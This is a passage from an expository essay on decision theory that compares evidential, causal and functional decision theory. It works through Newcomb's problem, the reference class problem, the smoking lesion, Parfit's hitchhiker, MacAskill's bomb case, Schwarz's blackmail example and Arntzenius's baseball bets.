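The method doesn't work for every predictor. If a predictor runs a fixed number of simulations, a small change in the agent's probability of one-boxing can only slightly change the chance of a full box, but other predictors might react abruptly. Nozick's, for example, fills the box for someone certain to take one box but leaves it empty for someone who randomizes even slightly. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable view about who one might be will always make CDT agree with the best policy. Their results also require that choices made at different times are statistically independent once everyone's policies are fixed.

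A predictor might not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could still identify with the prediction, because anything certain to act exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. That is harder to believe if the predictor only read her DNA at birth. They note that in this case even a causalist who could commit herself at any time after her birth would commit to taking both boxes. They count as best the policy an *evidentialist* would have chosen in advance, so a causalist has to accept that standard before she has any reason to change her beliefs about who she is.

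## When people who did the same thing are not like you

Every comparison so far has relied on a record of other people's results. An evidentialist uses such a record to predict the result for one more player, but the people in it may differ from her in ways that make their results a poor guide to hers.

### The narrowest class with good statistics

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, introduces it with the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, it seems reasonable to give Flint a 0.05 probability of having them. But Flint is also a small dog, a brown dog and a dachshund, and fleas may be more or less common in each of those groups.

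In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. John Venn had published the key elements of this answer in 1866. Thorn states it as two principles, where freq(T | R) is the share of R's members that have the property T:

1. Anyone who knows that c belongs to R, and that freq(T | R) = u, has a reason to give probability u to c's having T.
2. This reason fails for someone who also knows that c belongs to a narrower class R′ within R, and that freq(T | R′) differs from u.

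This doesn't help when two classes overlap. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years. A dachshund is both, but its owner has no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach would have her make no judgement, but Thorn thinks she could reasonably put the probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

One can also get almost any answer by inventing a narrow class. Hardly any members of the class "Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve" live to be twelve, but that is no reason to expect Flint to die young. And if narrower is always better, the best class contains only Flint, and nobody knows whether the frequency in that class is 0 or 1.

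Henry Kyburg solved the problem of the one-member class by stating frequencies as intervals. Under his rule, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if the broader class's interval doesn't fit inside the narrower one's. The owner knows only that the frequency in Flint's own class lies between 0 and 1, so that class never overrides a broader one. Invented classes need a separate ban, and Thorn complains that earlier theories never explained which classes to ban.

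Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also arises for people who don't think of probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his argument and treats the choice of class as the real obstacle to inferring a probability for an individual. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can minimize the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single case. That may be enough for an insurer, but a player in Newcomb's problem has only a single case.

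Reichenbach's rule seems to favour the evidentialists' pool, because no player can tell whether she is in the narrower class of players with full boxes. A causalist can accept that pool for forecasting, because she denies only that an agent should choose the act with the best forecast. But the rule can also give bad forecasts.

### A treatment that looks deadly

The figures in this table are invented. They show how many patients died with and without some treatment.

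| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Mild cases | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All patients | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The treatment lowers mortality in both severe and mild cases, but treated patients have higher mortality overall than untreated ones because doctors gave it mostly to patients with severe cases. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox.

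A patient who knows that her case is severe should read the top row. She won't learn anything more about how ill she is by taking the treatment, so EDT and CDT both recommend it.

A patient may not know how severe her case is, perhaps because the clinic lost her test results. The narrowest class with statistics is then the bottom row. If she took her conditional probabilities from that row, she would expect a 33% chance of dying with the treatment and 20% without it, so by EDT she should refuse a treatment that helps everyone.

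She would be wrong to treat her own choice as though a doctor had made it after examining her. Treatment was evidence of severity in the records because the doctors knew how ill their patients were and chose accordingly. Nobody knows how ill she is, so her choice isn't evidence of severity. If half of all cases are severe, she should put the probability that hers is severe at 0.5, whether or not she takes the treatment. Her chance of dying is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% with the treatment, and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% without it.

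She belongs to a narrower class, patients who chose without knowing how ill they were, and there are no statistics for it. She can work out its figures only because she knows the mortality for each level of severity and why the doctors in the records chose as they did. Reichenbach's rule by itself doesn't require her to use that knowledge.

### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists usually discuss this kind of case through an example from Skyrms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking doesn't cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

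If she has the lesion, smoking is worth $11,000 in all and refraining $10,000. If she doesn't, the values are $991,000 and $990,000. CDT therefore recommends smoking. What EDT recommends depends on how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose that 80% of smokers have it and 20% of non-smokers. An agent who applies these figures to herself gets

V(smoke) = 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000

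V(refrain) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000,

where 0.206 and 0.794 are the chances of escaping cancer given each act. So she gives up a pleasure that can't hurt her, because giving it up is good news about her artery. Many philosophers think this shows that EDT is wrong.

But the lesion works by making people love smoking, and an agent can usually tell whether she wants a cigarette. Here is an invented population of 1,600 people, half of whom have the lesion:

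| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who crave cigarettes | 700, of whom 630 have the lesion (90%) | 100, of whom 90 have the lesion (90%) |
| People who don't | 100, of whom 10 have the lesion (10%) | 700, of whom 70 have the lesion (10%) |
| Everyone | 800, of whom 640 have the lesion (80%) | 800, of whom 160 have the lesion (20%) |

The bottom row gives the 80% and 20% used above. In the other rows, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion. For people who crave cigarettes,

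P(lesion | craves and smokes) = P(lesion | craves) = 0.9.

The craving *screens off* smoking from the lesion. If someone notices a craving, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. For her, V is $109,000 for smoking and $108,000 for refraining. For someone who notices no craving, the values are $893,000 and $892,000. EDT now recommends smoking to both, as CDT does.

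### Eells's tickle defence

Philosophers call this reply the *tickle defence*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with a Newcomb player who feels a tickle in her finger if and only if the opaque box is full. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, she learns nothing more about the money by taking one box.

A hidden cause needn't announce itself with a feeling, though. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

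1. Some common cause, such as a lesion or a feature of the agent's brain, influences both the state and her act.
2. If she is rational, it influences her act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. She believes that it works this way.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given this knowledge, her act is no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the state.
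5. Each state is therefore as probable given one act as given the other, and V and U recommend the same act.

The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. A player who works out from her beliefs and desires what the predictor must have seen is almost in the position of someone who can look into the box, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. Eells wanted this result because he was trying to make EDT agree with causalists' judgements. The argument doesn't help an evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to take only one box.

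Huttegger points out that Eells left it unclear where the relevant beliefs come from. A player's beliefs about the box depend partly on what she expects to do. What she expects to do depends on how she evaluates the acts, and that depends on her beliefs about the box. Richard Jeffrey, who developed modern EDT, said the relevant beliefs are the ones she has at the end of deliberation. Skyrms then asked where deliberation would end.

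Let q be the player's probability of taking both boxes. The strength of the evidence her act provides is the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. Skyrms supposed that this gap shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain what she will do. Suppose the gap is 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.5. EDT favours one box as long as the gap exceeds 0.001, so an undecided player leans further towards one box. When q has fallen to about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the acts tie. If q fell any lower, two-boxing would look better and q would rise again. The player therefore ends up almost certain to take one box, although Eells's argument was supposed to make her take both. She settles on two-boxing only if she was nearly certain of it from the start.

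Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shares with Eells and Jeffrey, and finds plausible models of deliberation in which EDT ends up making the same recommendation as CDT. The two theories can still disagree if the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

### Who gets news from her own act?

Schwarz gives a simpler example, in which everyone who flies first class is rich and most people in economy are comparatively poor. You can choose which ticket to buy, so the same reasoning as in the statistical argument for one-boxing implies that you should buy a first-class one. Schwarz uses this absurd advice to expose what he considers the fallacy in that argument.

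As he says, no existing decision theory recommends buying a first-class ticket on these grounds. An evidentialist can explain why. A traveller already knows roughly how much money she has, so her choice of ticket gives her no further evidence about her wealth. The same is true of the patient who knows how severe her case is, and of a player in Wells's game Bluecomb who knows the colour of her own eyes.

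The player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the corresponding fact about herself. She can't see into the box, and the predictor may have noticed a feature of her brain that she can't inspect. If her beliefs and desires don't reveal that feature, her choice still gives her evidence about whether the money is in the box.

José Luis Bermúdez doubts that this could happen in real life. According to Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases an agent can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses, so her choice adds nothing to it. EDT and CDT then agree, and since Bermúdez calls a case a Newcomb problem only if they disagree, he concludes that realistic Newcomb problems don't exist. Ahmed also rejects most of the proposed real-life examples. According to Schwarz's *Realistic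 Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one person's decision to cooperate is evidence that another person will cooperate too. Schwarz finds Newcomb's original problem less far-fetched, because the agent only has to *believe* that somebody has predicted her choice.

Reuben Stern, another contributor to the collection, questions whether the predictor's record applies to the agent. According to Gallow, Stern holds that, to the extent that norms of rational choice apply to you, nobody can predict what you will do. On this view, you should regard yourself as an exception even if the predictor has a good record with people in general. An evidentialist who believed this about herself would take both boxes.

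Stern concludes that the dispute between causalists and evidentialists is really about the nature of choice. Gallow replies that predictability matters only to evidentialists, since a causalist will take both boxes whether or not anyone can predict her. Gallow seems right. If a player's choice gives her no evidence about what the boxes contain, EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both, but the theories still disagree about what she should do if her choice does give her such evidence.

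### Sicker patients and HIV drugs

Critics of EDT have used HAART, a combination of drugs against HIV, as an example in an online dispute. Doctors often give HAART to patients who are already very sick, so the records show a higher death rate among patients who get it. The records may not include how sick each patient was. One critic argued that EDT judges the drugs by E[death | HAART], the death rate among patients who got them, and so advises doctors to withhold a treatment that saves lives. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect even when the records leave out a relevant fact, by making assumptions about what causes what. In the critic's view, anyone who does this is no longer following EDT.

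Defenders answered that an agent must condition on all her evidence, including facts missing from the records, such as that the doctors chose the sickest patients. She needs the probability of death given that *she* prescribes the drugs for her reasons, while the records show what happened when those doctors prescribed them for theirs. One defender expected this probability to match the result of a causal analysis and said he would count a mismatch as a failure of EDT. Another participant asked to see EDT's answer worked out in full.

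For a simple case it can be done in one line. Let A be the act, S the severity and E everything the doctor knows. Then

P(death | A, E) = Σ P(death | A, S, E) · P(S | A, E), summed over the levels of S.

If E screens off A from S, then P(S | A, E) equals P(S | E), and the formula becomes the correction epidemiologists make. In the invented table, it gives 22.5% and 35%, the same chances as for the patient with the lost test results.

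The doctor still has to know or estimate the mortality for each level of severity. Pooled rates of 33% and 20% aren't enough, because a harmful drug could produce the same rates if doctors gave it to severe and mild cases alike. A causalist with the same records has the same problem. Causal assumptions can help, as the critic said, but an evidentialist can include them in E.

So confounded records don't force an evidentialist to give bad medical advice. One participant wondered how useful it is to clarify EDT until it turns into a theory with a different name, but the clarified theory still differs from CDT. Suppose a doctor unconsciously picks up signs of severity that influence her prescriptions but that she can't report. Prescribing the drugs would then be evidence that the patient is very ill, even given everything she knows. If that evidence were strong enough, she shouldn't prescribe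 them according to EDT, whereas according to CDT she should ignore the evidence.

### Finding one's peers

In *Counterfactuals from Symmetry*, Johnston wants to define what would happen if an agent did something by what did happen to agents like her. A set of agents are *peers* if all those who took the same act got the same result. The results of an agent's peers define a function K from acts to results, so she can reason that if she, or someone essentially identical to her, does a, the result will be K(a).

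In Johnston's version of Newcomb's problem, every one-boxer so far has received $1,000,000 and every two-boxer $100. The two groups together fit the definition, and a newcomer who counts herself among them will take one box. If she instead counted only the two-boxers as her peers and then took one box, she would have to expect the same results as people who took both, which Johnston thinks would be surprising.

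If the predictor is fallible, say 90% reliable, some one-boxers get a million dollars and others get nothing, so the players as a whole are no longer peers. The players with full boxes are peers, because every one-boxer among them gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,001,000. So a strict reading of the definition gives the causalist's same-state groups. Johnston admits that the definition is unreasonably strict and that results involving chance need a looser version, which could make all the players peers again.

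Any two agents who did different things also automatically count as peers, since they are not a pair who did the same thing with different results. Comparing a one-boxer who has a million dollars with a two-boxer who has $1,000 makes one-boxing look better, while comparing him with a lucky two-boxer makes two-boxing look better. Johnston regards this as the central difficulty, because a useful definition would have to count some people who acted differently as peers but not others.

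Another problem, from the discussion of Johnston's proposal, is that an agent usually knows more about her own reasons than about other people's. Another player may have taken both boxes because the predictor had secretly promised him $2 million for doing so. His result is no guide for someone who takes both boxes because she finds the dominance argument convincing.

### The same act, the same reasons or the same procedure

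Doing the same thing as you isn't enough to make someone a good comparison. If it were, buying a first-class ticket would give you a reason to expect to be rich. If we also require the same reasons, we exclude the passengers who bought their tickets because they were rich, and the doctors who prescribed HAART because their patients were very sick. The smokers on record may be a poor comparison too. If everyone in the lesion world followed EDT, used the raw statistics and didn't know whether they had the lesion, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The smokers on record must have decided in some other way, so an evidentialist has little reason to think that smoking would put her in their position.

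But the reasons can't be exactly the same. People with the same beliefs, desires and decision rule will all do the same thing, apart from slips and ties, so a record of them would show how one act turned out and include almost nobody who had done the other. To compare the acts, an agent has to include people who differ from her somehow and judge whether that difference affected their results other than through the act.

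Followers of FDT look for likeness in the decision procedure, both in the predictor and in the other players. Yudkowsky and Soares support their distinction between predictors and lesions by imagining that someone offers a causalist two binding commitments. One would take effect before the prediction and make her take a single box. The other would take effect before the cancer spreads and stop her from smoking. She would accept the first because it makes a full box more likely, and refuse the second because it would not improve her health. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, and that one can consistently smoke and take one box. The causalist can reply, as she can to Greene's third experiment, that she faces the boxes at a later point.

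Someone who follows FDT therefore needs to know whether the predictor modelled the decisions of the players in the record. An evidentialist needs to know whether the correlation between act and state persists among people who know what she knows and have thought about the choice as she has. In the invented smoking table, the correlation disappears when one looks only at people who crave cigarettes, or only at people who don't. Philosophers usually stipulate that it persists in Newcomb's problem. An actual record could hardly establish this, because it would need many people who shared her evidence and way of thinking but chose differently.

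## Whether to count those who never reached your situation

A record of people who share an agent's evidence and way of thinking can still leave out what happened to those who were stopped before they could make the choice. An agent who knows that she reached the choice has to decide whether the results of those who didn't should matter to her.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will go to a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

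Suppose that 1,000 hitchhikers would pay on arrival, that another 1,000 would not, and that all of them promise to.

| | Reach the city | Die in the desert | Average among those who reach the city | Average among all hitchhikers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 990 | 10 | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Would refuse | 10 | 990 | $0 | −$990,000 |

In the city, refusers are $1,000 better off than payers. Among all the hitchhikers, payers are better off by an average of $979,010.

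CDT recommends refusing, because the agent is already safe and gains nothing by paying. EDT also recommends refusing, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about what is in a box she can't see into. In the city, she already knows that the driver rescued her, so refusing is no longer evidence that she'll be left in the desert. An agent who follows either theory and foresees this in the desert can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her there.

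Many people feel that she should pay, but some may be thinking of gratitude or honesty. To remove those feelings, imagine a driver who rescues a whole family, demands that half of them die afterwards, and says that it's fair to deceive him. Refusing him seems much less shabby. The arithmetic has the same form as before, as long as the family would rather lose half its members than all of them.

### Whose average to maximize

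In an online discussion of the hitchhiker, one participant asked which average a rational agent should try to raise. In that version, the driver always rescues people who would pay and rescues a random 1% of the others, so what the agents would choose affects how many of them reach the city, where they make the choice.

Either choice looks right just after the agent has made it. If she refuses, she can infer that she was one of the lucky 1% and would have reached the city anyway. If she pays, she thinks there is a 99% chance that she would have died had she been someone who refuses. She may regret paying if she later learns that she was one of the lucky 1%.

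The participant tried three rules. The first judges each option by the average result among people who would be in the agent's situation if they chose that option. Under this rule, refusing does better, averaging $0 against −$1,000 for paying. But if the driver predicts perfectly, no refusers reach the city, so there are no results to average. The second rule counts an empty group as zero, which makes refusing look best, and the agent dies. The third rules out any option that leaves the group empty. This gets her to the city, but it fails against a perfect blackmailer who threatens only people who would pay. Nobody who would refuse is ever threatened, so the rule excludes refusing and makes her pay.

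The first rule also gives an odd result when the choice affects how many people exist. A genie offers an agent either $1,000,001 or $10. If he expects her to take the larger sum, he creates 999,999 copies of her, who make the same choice but get only $1 each. Those who choose the larger sum then get $2 on average, so the rule favours taking $10.

The second rule compares two options at a time and counts everyone who would be in the agent's situation under either of them. It recommends paying the driver, but it can rank options in a cycle. Suppose three identical people face options A, B and C. Under A, the first person comes to town and the third gets $1. Under B, the second comes to town and the first gets $1. Under C, the third comes to town and the second gets $1. When the agent compares A with B, only the first two people count, and B is better because the first gets $1 under B, while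 neither gets anything under A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

The third rule avoids circles by counting everyone who would be in the agent's situation under at least one available option. It also recommends paying. But adding a disastrous option that nobody would choose can bring another person into the group and thereby reverse the ranking of the remaining options. In the participant's example, A averages 3 and B averages 4. Adding a catastrophe button that nobody will press changes the averages to 2 for A and −333 for B.

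Another participant replied that these difficulties arise only if the reference class depends on what the agent observes, so the class should not depend on that. An agent who expected to meet the driver, and who could change how she makes decisions, would turn herself into someone who pays. The first participant asked how to choose a class without using observations. The second suggested grouping agents who share an earlier stage, such as the hitchhiker before the driver arrived. This works in simple stories where everyone knows which agents developed from which earlier ones. Real agents are uncertain about that too, and the second participant admitted that the proposal applied only to problems simplified enough to remove this uncertainty.

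Choosing the class doesn't settle how to average over it either. Suppose an event with probability 1/4 would create eight extra copies of an agent, and everyone then chooses between receiving $1 if the event happened and $1 if it didn't. If every person counts equally, the first bet is worth 1/4 × 9 = $2.25 and the second 3/4 × 1 = $0.75. If we average within each possibility first, they are worth $0.25 and $0.75. The better bet therefore depends on the averaging method, even though the class contains the same people. The participant who posed the question was inclined to conclude that there may be no best decision when the choice affects who is in the class.

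### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to taking only the million and leaving the $1,000 in their version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing that the second box is full.

A calculation confirms this if the predictor is 99% reliable and everyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000. If we add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhikers' results, dying becomes $1,000, which is what a player with an empty box gets, paying becomes $1,000,000, and refusing becomes $1,001,000. The gap between the two groups' overall averages is $979,010 in both problems. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes therefore needs a reason other than the probabilities or payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that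 such people are influenced by the vivid description of the money, or by the thought of betraying someone who saved their life.

Gibbard and Harper used a case with transparent boxes to argue against one-boxers. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe does the same by bringing up Fred, who took a million from transparent boxes and left the $1,000 beside it. If Fred's wealth counted as evidence that he chose well, Erica would have to approve of a choice that is a mistake by her own standards. Erica rejects the comparison because Fred had different evidence.

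Chloe the two-boxer says that if it's unfair to compare Erica with Fred, it's also unfair to compare Chloe with Erica, who has a million dollars in front of her more often. Erica can answer that she knew her box was empty when Fred's was full, whereas neither she nor Chloe knew what the closed box held. This difference explains why Erica might treat the two comparisons differently, but it doesn't prove that what an agent knows is the right thing to hold fixed.

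Erica also has to defend her position against people who agree with Fred. As Schwarz argued, people like Fred do better in statistics about everyone who plays with transparent boxes. Erica can set those statistics aside only by insisting that foresight starts after the player has seen the boxes.

The dispute has at least three positions. Someone who scores policies counts all the players. An evidentialist counts only players who have seen what she has seen, and a causalist counts only players whose boxes hold the same amount as hers. When the boxes are open, the last two groups are the same, which is why CDT and EDT agree about Fred. Chloe's complaint works against anyone who thinks wealth alone shows who chose well, but Erica never held that view.

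### Paying not to look

An evidentialist's group shrinks when she learns something, so she may want to avoid learning it. Wells shows this with a game he calls Viewcomb. It works like Newcomb's problem, except that the player can either look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking.

A causalist looks and then takes both boxes, as she would have done anyway. An evidentialist reasons as follows, if the predictor is 90% reliable:

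1. If I look, I'll take both boxes whatever I see, because the contents will no longer be in doubt.
2. Taking both boxes is evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty, so looking has an expected return of $101,000.
3. If I pay the fee, I'll take only the opaque box, which has an expected return of $900,000 minus the fee.

She should therefore pay up to $799,000 not to see inside a box that she is about to open.

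This looks like a serious embarrassment for EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of case against it. They think a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, since she could always ignore it. But Wells points out that the game doesn't show evidentialists ending up poorer than causalists. With a fee of $100, for example, the averages are:

| | Average return |
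|---|---|
| Look, then take both boxes (causalist) | $101,000 |
| Pay the fee, then take only the opaque box (evidentialist) | $899,900 |
| Look, then take only the opaque box whatever it holds | $900,000 |

Wells calls people in the bottom row insane because some of them see that the opaque box is empty and still take only that box, leaving $1,000 behind. They are nevertheless the richest, because they had more full boxes. Wells thinks this should weaken any remaining sympathy for the argument from riches. An evidentialist can reply, as she did about Fred, that a player who has looked faces a different choice. But when deciding whether to pay the fee, she would prefer to be someone who looks and then takes only the opaque box. She pays because she knows she wouldn't take only that box after looking.

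Someone with Fred's policy would leave the $1,000 only if the box was full, and so would avoid the insane players' worst mistake. But the predictor in Viewcomb forecasts only whether the player will take one box or two, and Fred's policy makes either forecast come true. If she expects him to take one box, she puts in the million and he takes one, and if she expects him to take two, she leaves the million out and he takes two. Her reliability therefore doesn't determine how often Fred would find the million. It does in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the predictor forecasts what he would do on seeing a full box.

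### A visible bomb

Counting everyone is easy to accept when it means giving up $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where it means giving up one's life. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left sets off any bomb inside it, which would burn her slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected the agent to take Left. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note saying that the predictor expected her to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation, and she will never face another prediction.

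MacAskill's predictor worked by simulating the agent, but he doesn't say what the simulation saw. A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*. With that reading, imagine 10²⁴ agents with each policy, and suppose that everyone who finds Left empty takes it for free:

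| What the agent would do on seeing a bomb | Agents who see a bomb | Agents who find Left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1, who burns to death | All the others, who pay nothing |
| Take Right | All but 1, who pay $100 each | 1, who pays nothing |

An agent who chooses between these policies before looking weighs $100 against a one in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death. Taking Left is the better policy unless she would pay more than about $10²⁶ to avoid that death. People routinely accept far larger risks to save $100. But among the agents who have seen a bomb, those who take Right do better, because they lose only $100 while the one who takes Left burns to death.

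FDT recommends taking Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent who is certain of her state and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He adds that one could state a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain, in case someone objects that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of such things.

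The replies to MacAskill's post include several defences of FDT. One is that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's problem, because the hitchhiker in the city has no uncertainty left either. Another commenter describes a bet with a predictor on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. If she wins, the predictor pays only if he expects she would have paid after losing. Agents who pay when they lose gain 50 cents a bet on average, while those who refuse gain nothing. But anyone who has just lost is certain to be $1 better off by not paying, so an agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs can never profit from the bet. The agent loses the coin toss half the time, so one can't dismiss the case as rare.

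Defenders also compare MacAskill's objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. They say we should judge passengers by what they knew when they boarded. This comparison is less convincing because the passengers decided before the crash. The agent facing the bomb is more like a passenger who has learned that the plane will crash and can still get off. A good policy tells that passenger to get off, since being willing to do so doesn't make planes less safe. But being willing to take Right does make a bomb more likely, at least in FDT's sense of dependence. The coin bet shares this feature, so it is a better comparison.

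The choice also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, whatever she would do about a bomb. A bomb would then mean only that the predictor made a mistake, and one commenter points out that even someone who scores policies would take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A selfish agent might then take Right, reasoning that a simulation has nothing to lose, since it ends once it has chosen, while a real person who takes Left will burn. The commenter thinks policy scoring can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

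### Schwarz on blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, FDT, is wrong. In one of his examples, a person has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. According to FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive a threat. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who has already received one.

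FDT recommends refusing less often than this suggests. Suppose paying costs $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens 99% of people who would pay and 1% of people who would refuse. Payers then lose 99 cents on average, and refusers lose $1,000, so even someone who counts the people who were never threatened should pay. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. When a commenter raised the general point, Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but said that his objection needs only a possible case in which FDT recommends refusing.

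Schwarz's deeper complaint is that FDT evaluates an act by looking at situations in which the agent doesn't perform it, which he finds strange. On FDT, the main benefit of being disposed to refuse comes from cases where nobody makes a threat, so there is nothing to refuse. Defenders think this is what one should expect when other people react to what an agent *would* do.

Schwarz says that whether FDT's followers fare better depends on how one measures success. People already facing the blackmailer, or two visible boxes, do better with CDT. He grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, because they get into different situations. But he would rather judge the theories by how well people do with them in many different problems, regardless of how those people came to face the problems. Every agent in that test starts inside the problem, so the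 test leaves out anyone who never reached it. He admits he can't prove that this test is better.

He also suggests that an agent can get the benefits of refusing by having different desires, without changing her decision theory. A victim proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse if she follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Likewise, a hitchhiker who would mind breaking her promise more than losing $1,000 can follow CDT and pay. Such desires would help in many ordinary dealings with other people, but this approach doesn't help an agent who cares only about money.

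### What each side has to accept

People who judge a policy by comparing only agents in the same situation must accept that agents who follow their advice will usually die in Parfit's desert, unless those agents bind themselves beforehand or care about something besides their own welfare. CDT itself advises an agent to bind herself if she gets the chance before the driver judges her. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory shouldn't tell people to stop following it. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way.

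MacAskill allows both comparisons by judging acts and characters separately. In his view, it can be best to be the kind of person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act once one is in the city. He accepts that someone with the best character will sometimes knowingly act irrationally. One of FDT's defenders finds this unstable, because the best way of making decisions ought to lead to the best acts. The post on commitment theory agrees with MacAskill about how to use the word "rational", but still has the agent take Left and burn to death. It describes her as honoring a commitment that would have been good to make earlier, and compares decision theory with the study of when to make oneself act irrationally.

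People who count everyone must accept that too, and they must also say from what point they start counting. MacAskill imagines someone who used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches but has since discovered that he prefers hummus. Surely he shouldn't choose by his old beliefs. A defender of counting everyone replies that the best policy by those old beliefs was to try both and choose whichever he liked. So counting from an earlier point doesn't mean ignoring what one has learned. It does mean that the earlier point has to be specified, and the same defender says that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it.

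The bomb case has a natural starting point, before the prediction. Real cases often have none, and in an example from Schwarz the starting point has to be before the agent's birth. Someone is wondering whether to have children. She knows that they would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she probably wouldn't exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have them and be miserable. Critics object that her father's choice can't have been quite the same, or that the comparison gives followers of CDT better options. But if a shared decision procedure links the two choices, the people missing from her situation were never born, and she has to decide what results to assign them before she can take an average.

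An agent could also take a middle position and stick to a policy only when it has already helped her. She would then pay the driver, since a hitchhiker who has reached the city very probably owes her life to being someone who pays. But she would take Right on seeing the bomb, since she has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left. A good predictor would foresee this and put a bomb in Left, so she would almost always lose $100. Most people would think that a small price for never burning. The same attitude would be much more expensive with a blackmailer who asks for $99,000 to prevent a loss of $100,000.

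## Games in which the comparison turns against those who use it

One-boxers who point to their wealth have Newcomb's problem in mind, where they average $799,000 more than two-boxers in the pooled comparison. But if greater average wealth is a sign of rational choice there, it should also be a sign of it in other games, and philosophers have described several in which evidentialists end up poorer.

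### Bets on baseball

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines a bettor called Mary, who bets on every game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of the time. For each game she has to pick one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

On these odds, betting on the Yankees gains an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents a game, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. But just before Mary places each bet, a perfect predictor of her bets and the games tells her whether she will win.

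Mary follows EDT. If she hears that she will win her bet, she can expect $1 from betting on the Yankees and $2 from betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, a bet on the Yankees will cost her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox only $1. So she bets on the Red Sox every time, although she knows they lose nine games out of ten.

Arntzenius's causalist takes no notice of the announcement. Her bet can't affect the game, and "you will win your bet" doesn't by itself indicate which team will win. She still gives the Yankees a 90% chance and bets on them every time. If each of them bets on 1,000 games, of which the Yankees win 900, the results are:

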